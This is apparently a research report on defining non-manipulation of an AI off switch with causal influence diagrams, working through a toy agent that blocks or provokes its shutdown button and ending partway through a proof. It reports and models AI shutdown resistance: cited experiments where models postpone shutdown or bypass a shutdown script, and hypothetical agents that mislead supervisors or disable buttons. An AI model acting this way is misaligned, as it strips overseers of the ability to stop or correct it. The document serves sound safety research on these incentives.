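# Defining non-manipulation of an off switch with causal influence diagrams

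## What an off switch asks of an agent, and how causal diagrams describe it

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that people can turn off and that does useful work until they do. An ordinary switch is enough for most machines, because nothing the machine does affects whether someone uses the switch. An agent that can plan and act in the world around its switch may always stop when a person asks it to, but still try to prevent anyone from asking, for example by disabling the button or misleading its supervisor. It may also try to cause the request. Causal influence diagrams are one of the more precise tools for stating what a designer should require of such an agent. A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what in a decision problem, in which some nodes represent the agent's decisions and others represent the quantities it maximises.

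A button press (B = 1) here means that a human asks the agent to halt, through a physical button or another channel. B = 0 means that no human asks.

### The separate demands

Most later work starts from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and lists four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least notify the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

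For the button alone, Soares and colleagues restate this as five requirements on the agent's utility function, the score whose expected value the agent maximises. The function must reward shutting down after a press. It must give no incentive to prevent a press and no incentive to cause one. It must reward building further agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the function its programmers originally wrote for the task.

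These five are conditions on incentives, whereas the four criteria of corrigibility mostly describe conduct. Soares and colleagues made this change because they would rather have an agent with no incentive to mislead its programmers. Subtracting a penalty for deceiving people or blocking access to the button can leave that incentive in place, and the agent then has reason to look for exotic ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to run such a search at all, even if the designers expect it to fail.

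Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the problem to three conditions: the agent shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, it does not try to prevent or cause a press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition is there because an agent that never does anything trivially meets the first two, and because developers who can build only safe but useless agents may build useful but unsafe ones instead. Thornley says this is narrower than corrigibility, which also requires the agent to repair the button, accept changes to its design, and keep doing both as it creates subagents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still uses the three-part version, in nearly the same words.

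That leaves four separate requirements: the agent should halt after a press, not try to cause or prevent one, keep the switch working, and otherwise do its task. An agent can meet some and fail others. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give the example of a chatbot rewarded in training for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, which fails the second requirement, or it might open a new chat window after the user has asked, which fails the first.

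How an agent handles one demand is therefore weak evidence of how it handles another. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests of whether AI models stop on request. They took recordings of agents partway through software tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and noted what the model under test did next. The models could check a signature on the request to confirm it came from the trusted operator. Pooled over seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions of real developers, though Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one of the benchmarks. Some failures came after the model had verified the signature. Kimi K3, for example, postponed one shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

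These numbers are useful evidence about the first demand but provide none about the second, because the experimenters decided when the request would arrive and nothing the model did beforehand could change how likely it was.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the second demand's ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops its ban on causing them, because it need not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and argue for agents that have shutdown as their goal. Such an agent would press its own off button if it had access to it. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent has a great deal to gain from a press but cannot reach the button, it might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. Thorstad's milder point still holds,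 since warning people about a fault is different from threatening them, but the word "cause" covers both.

### Three readings of "does not cause or prevent the press"

Under the strictest reading, the agent must not affect the button at all, so whatever the agent does, the button behaves as it would have under some reference course of action. Few useful agents could meet this requirement, because ordinary work changes the chance of a press. A supervisor has less reason to stop a warehouse robot after watching it work well, and more reason after watching it drop a crate. Some of these effects are welcome. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. The impact incentive, in Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), is a formal notion close to the strictest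 reading. It is present when every optimal way of acting moves a variable away from the values it has under a chosen baseline, whether the agent gains by the change or only produces it as a side effect.

On a second reading, the agent must have no incentive to influence the button. Its work may affect the button, but not as a means of getting more utility. The warehouse robot meets this condition if the lower chance of a press adds nothing to its expected utility, but not if good work gives it more utility partly because people let it run. The next section defines the formal version of this condition, the absence of an instrumental control incentive on B.

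One can also require that an agent not intend to influence the button. This requirement concerns the particular agent's reasons, specifically whether the effect on the button was part of what made its way of acting better than the alternatives. Carey evaluates intention in a model of the agent's beliefs but incentives in a model of its real situation, so an agent can have one without the other. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a press will leave it worse off may intend to block the press while having no incentive to do so.

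From here on, this report defines non-manipulation by the second reading and uses the other two as checks. This reading matches the form of Soares and colleagues' requirements, and a designer can aim at it by choosing the objective, without having to inspect the agent's reasons. It also partly weakens Thorstad's objection. An agent that truthfully reports its own fault may well cause a press, and the second reading allows the report as long as the agent gains nothing through the press that follows. The drawback is that an agent can considerably change the chance of a press as a side effect and still satisfy the definition.

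### The running example

An agent has a task worth 10 to it. If nobody presses the button it finishes the task and earns 10; if someone does, it halts and earns 0. Before that point it chooses one of three actions:

- It can leave the button alone, in which case the chance of a press is 30%.
- It can block the button, which costs 1 and cuts the chance of a press to 5%.
- It can provoke a press, which costs 1 and raises the chance to 90%.

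The three actions follow Thornley, who lets an agent choose between Leave, Prevent and Cause. Leave carries some chance of a press, Prevent a smaller chance and Cause a larger one. The loss of task value follows Soares and colleagues, who ask when an agent would give up some of that value to change the chance of a press.

The example simplifies by assuming that a press always halts the agent, so the first and third demands hold by assumption and only the second is in question. (Carey and Everitt's more general model has a separate decision to obey, and a separate variable for whether the agent and its subagents have shut down.) It also treats a press as only an interruption, so the finished task is worth 10 whether or not the human had good reason to stop it. Thorstad criticizes Thornley's treatment on this point, arguing that a request to halt is evidence that continuing may do harm, and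 that an agent that gives weight to harm might therefore prefer to stop. The agent in the example gives weight only to its 10 and its costs.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The claim that blocking the button is a means to utility is a causal claim, which a table of probabilities cannot express. Carey gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. Someone who transplants healthy grass into the garden learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability that it is on stays at 0.5. Switching the sprinkler on, however, raises the chance of healthy grass to 0.9. Observing a variable and setting it can therefore support different inferences, depending on which variable causes which.

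A structural causal model, a formalism due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, builds in the direction of cause. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it by four components:

- a set of endogenous variables, the quantities that the model sets out to explain;
- an exogenous or background variable for each of them, standing for factors that the model leaves out;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and its own background variable;
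- a probability distribution over the background variables, under which they are independent of one another.

The functions must not form a cycle. All randomness in the model comes from the background variables, whose values Everitt and colleagues write together as ε. These values determine the values of all the other variables.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the transplanted grass example, the gardener sets the state of the grass by hand, so the function that tied it to the sprinkler no longer applies. The value that another variable W takes under the intervention is its potential response, written W_x. For the same ε, W(ε) is what actually happens and W_x(ε) is what would have happened had X been x. A structural causal model can therefore be used to answer questions about a single occasion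 as well as about frequencies.

For the button, let D be the agent's action, and let the background variable of B be a number from 1 to 20, each equally likely. This number represents everything outside the model, about the human and the surroundings, that affects whether the button is pressed. Suppose the button is pressed on 1 to 6 if the agent leaves it alone, only on 1 if the agent blocks, and on 1 to 18 if the agent provokes. These three rules define the potential responses B_leave, B_block and B_provoke, respectively.

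| Background number | Chance | B_leave | B_block | B_provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 6 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 18 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 or 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows with a 1 in each column add up to the 30%, 5% and 90% in the example. Unlike those three percentages, the table also shows that on a quarter of all occasions (the second row), a human would have pressed the button if the agent had left it alone, but blocking prevents the press.

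This extra content is an assumption. If the model used an independent random draw for each action, the three percentages would be the same, but the chance that a press would follow under both leaving and blocking would be 1.5% (0.30 × 0.05) instead of the table's 5%. No experiment can directly distinguish the two models, because the agent performs only one action on any one occasion. Carey acknowledges that comparisons across hypothetical worlds are criticized for this reason, but finds that the thesis cannot always avoid them. The agent's expected utilities in the example are the same in both models.

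The definition of an incentive also requires a nested potential response, in which an intervention sets a variable to a value that is itself a potential response. Suppose that the background number is 4 and the agent blocks. The button is not pressed, and the agent's utility is 10 minus the 1 it loses by blocking, which is 9. If the action stays at "block" but the button takes the value it would have had under "leave", written B_leave and equal to 1 on this occasion, the agent halts and its utility is 0 − 1 = −1. This utility is written U_{B_leave}. Everitt and colleagues describe the construction as carrying the effect of one intervention to the utility only through the chosen variable. The difference between 9 and −1 is therefore what blocking gained through the button on this occasion, with its other consequences held fixed.

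### Diagrams, policies and the best choice

A causal influence diagram shows which variables directly affect which, without giving the functions or the numbers. It is a directed graph without cycles, made up of decision nodes, utility nodes, and ordinary nodes that Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it decides.

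In the diagram for the running example, D is the decision, B the button and U the utility. An arrow runs from D to B because the action changes the chance of a press. Another runs from B to U because the agent loses its 10 units of utility if the button is pressed. A third runs from D to U because blocking and provoking each reduce utility by 1, whether or not the button is pressed. No arrow enters D, so the agent decides without observing anything.

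Much of the information in a causal diagram is in which arrows are missing. If the button were behind a door that the agent could neither open nor influence anyone to open, and none of the agent's other actions affected the human, there would be no arrow from D to B. Blocking would then serve no purpose, even though the agent's program was unchanged.

Adding the functions and the background probabilities turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model, which is a structural causal model whose decisions have no functions. In the example, the function for B is the rule behind the table, and the function for U is 10 × (1 − B) minus the cost of the action. D has no function until a policy supplies one. A policy is a rule that picks a decision from what the agent observes, and it may also use a private source of randomness. Once a policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural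 causal model, and interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning. Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total utility.

Since the agent in the example observes nothing, its policy is just an action, or a lottery over actions. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.70 × 10 = 7, blocking has 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, and provoking has 0.10 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the optimal policy is to block. The agent loses 1 unit of utility by blocking, but it cuts the chance of a press by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to it. It also halts whenever the button is pressed, so a test of the kind that Biyani and colleagues ran would find nothing wrong with it.

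Thornley proves a more general result for actions that have no downside of their own. Under six conditions on the agent's preferences and foresight, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably choose Cause. The probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, which the running example assumes agree with the model.

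Provoking looks foolish at these payoffs, but a higher payoff for halting can make it the best option. If the payoff for halting were 12, leaving the button alone would be worth 7 + 0.30 × 12 = 10.6, blocking 9.1, and provoking 10.8. Blocking is best while the payoff for halting is below 6, and provoking is best once it exceeds about 11.7. Soares and colleagues prove the general pattern that the agent accepts a loss to make a press less likely if the payoff for halting is too low, or more likely if it is too high.

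The agent leaves the button alone when the payoff for halting is between those two figures, but unless that payoff is exactly 10, it does so only because interfering carries a penalty. If the penalty for blocking or provoking were 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.6 and about 10.2. An agent that found ways to influence the human with a smaller penalty would therefore start to interfere at payoffs where it had previously left the button alone.

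## Instrumental control incentives on the button

In the running example, the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to block its button, so it must gain more than 1 through the button. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on the button when it can gain or lose utility through the button. The first work on incentives in causal influence diagrams used value of control, an older notion from decision analysis that applies to too many variables.

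### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting the variable itself. Everitt and colleagues define it by comparing two maxima. One is the best expected utility the agent can reach by choosing a policy π. The other is the best it could reach by choosing both π and a new function g for the variable, here B:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

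The new function may use only the inputs that the old one had. If the agent in the example could choose this function, it would always set B to 0, leave the button alone and earn 10. Without this power, the best it can do is 8.5, so control of B is worth 1.5 to it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison to define an incentive to influence a variable, or "intervention incentive". To find such incentives in a diagram, one deletes the arrows from useless observations into the decision, then looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. The path may run through the decision, because an agent can gain from better information as well as from direct control. In the paper's example, a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a step counter would gain from more accurate firmware in the counter.

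This procedure does not test whether the agent can affect the variable. Suppose the button is behind the locked door of the previous section, so that the chance of a press is 30% whatever the agent does. The agent's best expected utility is 7, and it would still get 10 if it could dictate B. The value of control is therefore 3, twice as much as for the agent that can block. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism using chess, where a program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it.

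The problem also appears in one of the 2019 paper's applications. A question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions might gain by making self-fulfilling prophecies. One proposed safeguard is for the operators to flip a coin for each question. If it lands heads, they read the answer, but the reward is always 0. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system is rewarded for being right. The state of the world still determines the reward on tails, so the intervention incentive remains, and Everitt and colleagues have to point out separately that the system cannot act on it.

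They recognise that their definition covers variables the agent can't influence, just as people may wish gravity were weaker. They defend this on the grounds that a model only approximates reality, so an agent might find a route to a variable that its designers thought was safe. For instance, the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code. Value of control is therefore a reasonable guide to what an agent would want if it could reach the variable after all, but a poor guide to what it will do if it can't.

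### The definition

To be worth controlling, a variable must matter to utility and the agent must be able to affect it. Everitt and colleagues combine these conditions in the nested potential response U_{B_d}, the utility when the agent acts as its policy prescribes but the button behaves as if the agent had done d. There is an instrumental control incentive on B in a given decision context (the values of whatever the agent observes) if, for all optimal policies π*,

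E_π*[U_{B_d} | context] ≠ E_π*[U | context].

This definition doesn't specify which d it refers to, and neither does Carey's restatement. The earlier preprint by Carey and colleagues, which uses the shorter name "control incentive", specifies that for every optimal policy there must exist a context with positive probability and an alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. This report uses that reading from here on.

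If the definition required a difference for every d, no variable could ever have an incentive. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, and when d is the action that policy takes, B_d is B and the two sides are equal.

In the running example, the agent observes nothing, so there is only one context. The only optimal policy is to block. In the table, the action stays at "block", with its penalty of 1, and only the button's behavior changes.

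| Button behaves as under | Chance of a press | Expected utility | Difference from 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 30% | 6 | −2.5 |
| Block | 5% | 8.5 | 0 |
| Provoke | 90% | 0 | −8.5 |

The figure of 6 is 0.70 × 10 − 1. It differs from 8.5, so the incentive is present. The calculation uses only the chances of a press, so both of the previous section's models of the background randomness give the same result.

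The 2.5 is a natural indirect effect. Mediation analysis splits the effect of, say, a drug on strokes into the part that comes from lowering blood pressure and the part that comes about in other ways. Here the button takes the place of blood pressure. Blocking gains 2.5 through the button and loses 1 directly, for a total advantage of 1.5 over leaving the button alone. Carey and colleagues note that their definition is equivalent to a nonzero average natural indirect effect, in some context and for some alternative decision, under all optimal policies.

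The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the button only if influencing the button can bring a gain on average. Suppose the agent could only leave the button alone or move the presses from background numbers 1 to 6 to numbers 7 to 12. Moving them would change what happens on 60% of occasions, but the chance of a press would still be 30% and the agent would gain nothing on average. It would therefore have no incentive, even if the original presses were the ones the human had good reason to make.

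### An incentive without interference

An agent can have the incentive and still leave the button alone. Let r be the payoff for halting, which is 0 in the basic example. Then for any action d,

E[U_{B_d}] − E[U] = (r − 10) × (chance of a press under d − chance of a press under the agent's policy).

The actions all give different chances of a press, so the incentive is present for every r except 10. That includes nearly all of the range from 6 to about 11.7, where the agent leaves the button alone because of the utility it would lose by interfering. The definition is useful to a designer here, because that loss may shrink. Everitt and colleagues describe the test as whether the choice of action would matter if the agent could make it for its effect on one variable, independently of its other effects.

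The inequality sign also covers both directions, a gain from fewer presses and a gain from more.

Intention is harder to establish than an incentive. Under one of Carey's two formal versions, an agent that chooses the better of two policies intends to influence the button if that policy would do no better than the worse one once the button behaved as it would under the worse one. In the basic example, blocking earns 8.5, but it would earn only 6 if the button behaved as it does under "leave". That is below the 7 that leaving earns, so the agent blocks with the intention of influencing the button. If r is 8, leaving is best at 9.4 and blocking earns 8.9. Leaving would earn 9.9 if the button behaved as it does under blocking, so by this test the agent that leaves the button alone does not intend to influence it, even though the incentive is still present.

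### Reading the incentive off the diagram

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on B if and only if it contains a directed path from D through B to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The running example's diagram admits the incentive because it contains the path D → B → U. The direct arrow from D to U, which represents the utility lost by interfering, does not affect this result.

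For safety, the more important half of the theorem is that a diagram without the path rules out the incentive. The proof uses the fact that an intervention on a variable can change only that variable and its descendants. To show this, we fix the background values ε and go through the variables, taking causes before their effects. If a variable is neither the intervened variable nor one of its descendants, the same is true of its direct causes, so the earlier steps show that they keep their values. The variable's function and background value are also unchanged, so it keeps its value too.

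Now suppose no directed path leads from D through B to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from D to B, or none leads from B to any utility node, because otherwise the two paths could be joined.

- If no path leads from D to B, then B_d(ε) = B(ε) for every action d. Computing U_{B_d} means setting B to the value it already had, so U_{B_d}(ε) = U(ε).
- If no path leads from B to a utility node, then setting B to any value leaves every utility node unchanged. This includes the value B_d(ε), so again U_{B_d}(ε) = U(ε).

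In both cases the utilities are equal on every occasion. Their expectations are therefore equal in every context, and there is no incentive.

The proof does not assume that the policy is optimal. If the path is missing, a suboptimal or partly trained agent also gains no utility by influencing the button.

For the other half of the theorem, a model with the incentive can be built on any diagram that contains the path. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix all the others at 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If B instead takes the value it would have had under D = 0, that 0 is copied along the rest of the path to the utility node, and the agent earns 0. The two expected utilities differ, as the definition requires.

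A missing path excludes the incentive in every model with that diagram, whatever the probabilities and utilities, provided the arrows match the real causes. The presence of a path supports a weaker conclusion, that some choice of functions would produce the incentive, though the actual functions may not. Suppose the agent has two utility nodes, one giving 10 for finishing the task and the other giving 10 for halting. Both depend on B, so both arrows belong in the diagram, but their sum does not depend on B, so the incentive is absent.

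Such cancellations may be rare in models not designed to have them. Everitt and colleagues expected in 2019 that an existing theorem could be adapted to show that almost all probability distributions produce an incentive when the graph permits one. Five years later, Carey still lists the question as open. A proof would be of limited use to a designer who sets the payoff for halting at exactly 10, since that deliberately creates the exception. But it would suggest that a small error in the payoff brings the incentive back, as the formula above shows for this example.

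Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For instance, an agent might earn its utility from a supervisor's satisfaction, and satisfied supervisors might seldom press the button. The agent may then behave much as if a path to utility ran through B, even though none does.

### Ties, later decisions and strength

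The definition requires the two expectations to differ under all optimal policies, so an optimal agent may block the button even when it has no instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent in the basic example has a fourth action, selling its unfinished work for 8.5, which it keeps whether or not anyone presses the button. Selling is now optimal, and an agent that sells gets nothing through B, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But blocking also earns 8.5, so an optimal agent may still block. A designer who relies on a missing path avoids this problem, because the proof above covers every policy.

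The definition also assumes a single decision. When there are several, the incentive at one may depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens at 9 and 9. The agent has an incentive on the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it does with the second. Similarly, an agent that cut the button's wire in the morning has no incentive on the button in the afternoon, so the lack of an incentive then does not show that the agent has left the button alone. Carey proposes treating the other decisions as chance variables and looking for the path again. If the path is missing, there is no incentive at that decision, whatever the agent does at the others. One would have to repeat the check for each decision that could affect the button.

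A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Gains of 2.5 and 0.0025 through the button both count as incentives, and telling them apart requires filling in the functions and probabilities. The analysis also assumes that agents are optimal, which real agents are not. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a limit that more intelligent agents approach.

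### When an agent will act on the incentive

Thornley's theorem, which the previous section gave in outline, describes agents that will act on such an incentive. The agent has the same three kinds of action as in the running example, and it predicts one lottery over futures if a press happens and another if it does not. In Thorstad's restatement, the theorem makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
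- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it likes better.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the button.

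Roughly, the argument is that a forward-looking agent sees each action as a gamble between the pressed future and the unpressed one. Because the agent does not care in itself whether it manipulated the button, the three gambles differ only in the chance of a press. If it prefers the unpressed future, the gamble with the lowest chance of a press is best, so it prevents a press. If it prefers the pressed future, it causes one.

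These assumptions do not require the agent to maximise expected utility, so the theorem covers more agents than causal influence diagrams do. For an agent that does, the theorem's condition matches the formula above. The agent has the incentive when it values the two futures differently and can change the chance of a press. The sixth assumption rules out anything that might deter the agent, such as the utility it loses by interfering in the running example, so any preference between the two futures is enough to make it interfere.

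The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds towards having preferences only between histories of the same length. He objects that this makes the agents perform worse. In a grid where pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five, such an agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many more coins it could collect in the long one.

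### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad does not challenge the first five assumptions, but objects that the theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may drop it when told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step where a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that such a request can change the result in two ways. First, the request is evidence of possible harm, so the agent may come to prefer the future in which the button is pressed. Second, an agent that cares about human preferences will distinguish between disobeying a request and complying with it, which violates the sixth assumption.

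Thornley argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating their buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent needs this specific aversion only if it is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. The claim that agents would have this disposition would need its own argument.

Some evidence suggests that requests make this kind of difference. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still reached later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown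 happen.

The objection is weaker against non-manipulation than against disobedience. Once a human has asked the agent to halt, B is already 1, and only the agent's obedience is still in question. Non-manipulation concerns the period before the request, when an agent might act to keep anyone from asking. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem includes this requirement, but the extra step begins with the human's choice whether to ask, so the agent has no earlier chance to influence that choice.

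A change in the agent's beliefs may also reverse the incentive without removing it. Suppose a warning that is not a request to halt convinces the agent in the example that finishing the task carries a 20% risk of damage worth −100 to it. Finishing is now worth 10 − 20 = −10, and halting is still worth 0. If the chances of a press are unchanged, leaving the button alone is worth −7, blocking it −10.5 and provoking a press −2, so the agent provokes a press. Thorstad would not count this as a failure, having dropped the ban on causing requests, but it is still an instrumental control incentive.

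One could extend the objection to the earlier period by supposing that the agent values requests before they arrive, because they would warn it of harm it is about to do. Thorstad cites a line of work built on this idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to serve a human's goals while still learning what they are. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even when it has the same payoffs as a rational human, if the two do not see everything that matters. An AI that has seen something the human has not can expect some presses to be mistakes by the human's own standards, and so has a reason to prevent them. Some basic measures one might expect to help can make the AI's avoidance of shutdown worse.

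## Response incentives: why an agent that obeys the button gains a reason to control it

In the running example so far, pressing the button halts the agent. Many agents will instead receive a request to halt and decide whether to obey, so their designers have to give them a reason to do so. The obvious way is to penalize disobedience, but this also gives the agent a reason to prevent the request.

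### Halt or continue

Suppose the agent makes two decisions. At the first, D, it leaves the button alone, blocks it or provokes a press. The penalties and the chances of a press are the same as before. At the second, H, it sees whether anyone has pressed the button and decides whether to halt or continue. Halting adds 0 to the agent's utility.

If continuing always gives a reward of 10, the agent continues whether or not anyone presses the button. It gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks or provokes a press, so it has no reason to interfere. But the button is useless, because pressing it doesn't stop the agent.

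If the designer subtracts 20 from the agent's reward for continuing after a press, continuing yields −10 and halting yields 0, so the agent halts. But a press now reduces its reward from 10 to 0, which changes its first decision.

| First action | Expected utility if continuing always pays 10 | Expected utility with a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 7 |
| Block | 9 | 8.5 |
| Provoke | 9 | 0 |

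The agent has become obedient, and it has also started to block its button.

A larger penalty changes nothing, because the agent can always avoid it by halting. The agent therefore never loses more than 10 from a press, and every penalty above 10 gives the figures in the right-hand column. Penalties between 4 and 10 are worse, because the agent both ignores presses and tries to prevent them. With a penalty of 5, for example, it continues after a press because continuing still yields 5, and it also blocks the button because blocking is worth 8.75 and leaving the button alone is worth 8.5.

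### The definition

The reason to halt after a press is an example of a response incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) defines a policy as responding to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the agent's decision D for some background values ε, or D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) in potential-response notation. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

With the penalty of 20, there is a response incentive on B at H. Even after the agent blocks, a press still occurs 5% of the time, and continuing then would lose utility. Without the penalty, always continuing is optimal and does not depend on B, so there is no response incentive.

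Successful manipulation can also remove the response incentive. If blocking cut the chance of a press to zero, a policy of always continuing after blocking would meet the agent's objective as well as one of halting when asked.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable, so that the system shuts down when asked. But the definition requires only that the decision change, so an agent that worked faster after a press would also satisfy it. A later section defines obedience as a separate condition on behaviour.

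### Which observations matter

A response incentive on X is possible only if X affects something the agent observes and that observation is useful to the agent. One can check the first condition by following the arrows in the diagram, and the second by using d-separation, which tests whether one variable can carry information about another, given the variables whose values are already known.

Here a path may follow arrows in either direction. Whether information can pass along it depends on the variables in the middle:

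- In a chain, X → W → Y, or a fork, X ← W → Y, information passes unless one already knows W. In the fitness example that Everitt and colleagues used in 2019, a tracker estimates walking distance from the step count alone. Someone who knows the step count therefore learns nothing more about the user's physical activity from the estimate.
- In a collider, X → W ← Y, information passes only if one knows W or something downstream of it. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, and are unrelated until it rings. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

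A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it closes every path between them. X and Y are then independent, given those variables, in every model with that diagram.

An observation W is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect. In symbols, for a decision D with observations Pa_D,

W ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {W},

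where U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D. Any other observation is requisite. Deleting the arrows into D from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. If there is no such path, the agent can act optimally using only its requisite observations, and changes in X then cannot affect the decision, so at least one optimal policy ignores X. If there is a path, one can choose functions that send useful information along it, so that every optimal policy must respond to X.

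The earlier preprint by Carey and colleagues states the same test as three conditions. A directed path must run from X to some observation W, another directed path must run from the decision to a utility node, and W must be connected to that utility node by a path that conditioning on the decision and the other observations does not block. The second condition is needed because an agent has no use for information about an outcome it can't affect.

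For the button, we assume that the agent remembers its first action, so H has two observations, D and B. If continuing always gives a utility of 10, no arrow runs from B to U. The path B ← D → U is closed because the agent knows D, and B → H → U is closed because the test conditions on H. B is therefore nonrequisite, and no choice of numbers can produce a response incentive. The penalty adds a direct arrow from B to U, which conditioning cannot close, so B becomes requisite.

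### How value of information differs

The value of information of X is how much higher the agent's best achievable expected utility is when it observes X before deciding than when it doesn't. To find out whether a diagram admits a positive value, one adds an arrow from X to the decision and checks whether X is then a requisite observation.

In the version with the penalty, an agent that could not see the button would block it and always continue, for an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8. Seeing the button raises this to 8.5, a gain of 0.5. If the agent couldn't influence the button, seeing it would raise its best expected utility from 4 to 7, a gain of 3. The gain is smaller when the agent can block the button because blocking partly replaces the need to know about a press. Hiding the button would not stop the agent from blocking it, since the penalty still applies to presses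 the agent can't see.

A variable can have positive value of information even if it has no influence on the agent. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it.

A diagram can also admit a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information, as in a fairness example from *Agent Incentives*. A university wants to predict applicants' grades. In its model, race affects which high school a student attended, and the school affects the student's education and so their grades. Gender has no effect on any of these. The predictor sees gender and high school. Gender is nonrequisite, so there is no response incentive on it. High school is requisite, and race affects high school, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information,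 because it doesn't help predict grades once the predictor knows the high school.

Response incentives are unwelcome in this setting. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a protected attribute, such as race, would not have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this condition if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race, but race then gains value of information, so a predictor that later got access to race would use it. The same test detects whether a predictor relies on race and whether an agent has a reason to respond to its off switch.

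### From responding to controlling

The criteria for response and control incentives assume a single decision. To apply them here, we can fix the agent's rule at one decision and treat that rule as part of the environment. This is called imputing a policy.

In the version with the penalty, the agent's best rule at H is to halt after a press and continue otherwise, whatever it did earlier. Fixing this rule as the function for H makes H an ordinary variable and leaves D as the only decision. The result is the original running example, except that a press now halts the agent because the agent chooses to halt. The control incentive on B is therefore the same as before.

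The same step connects the two criteria in general:

1. Suppose a diagram admits a response incentive on B at H. By the response criterion, a directed path runs from B to H, and another runs from H to a utility node.
2. Suppose the first decision can affect the button, so that a directed path runs from D to B.
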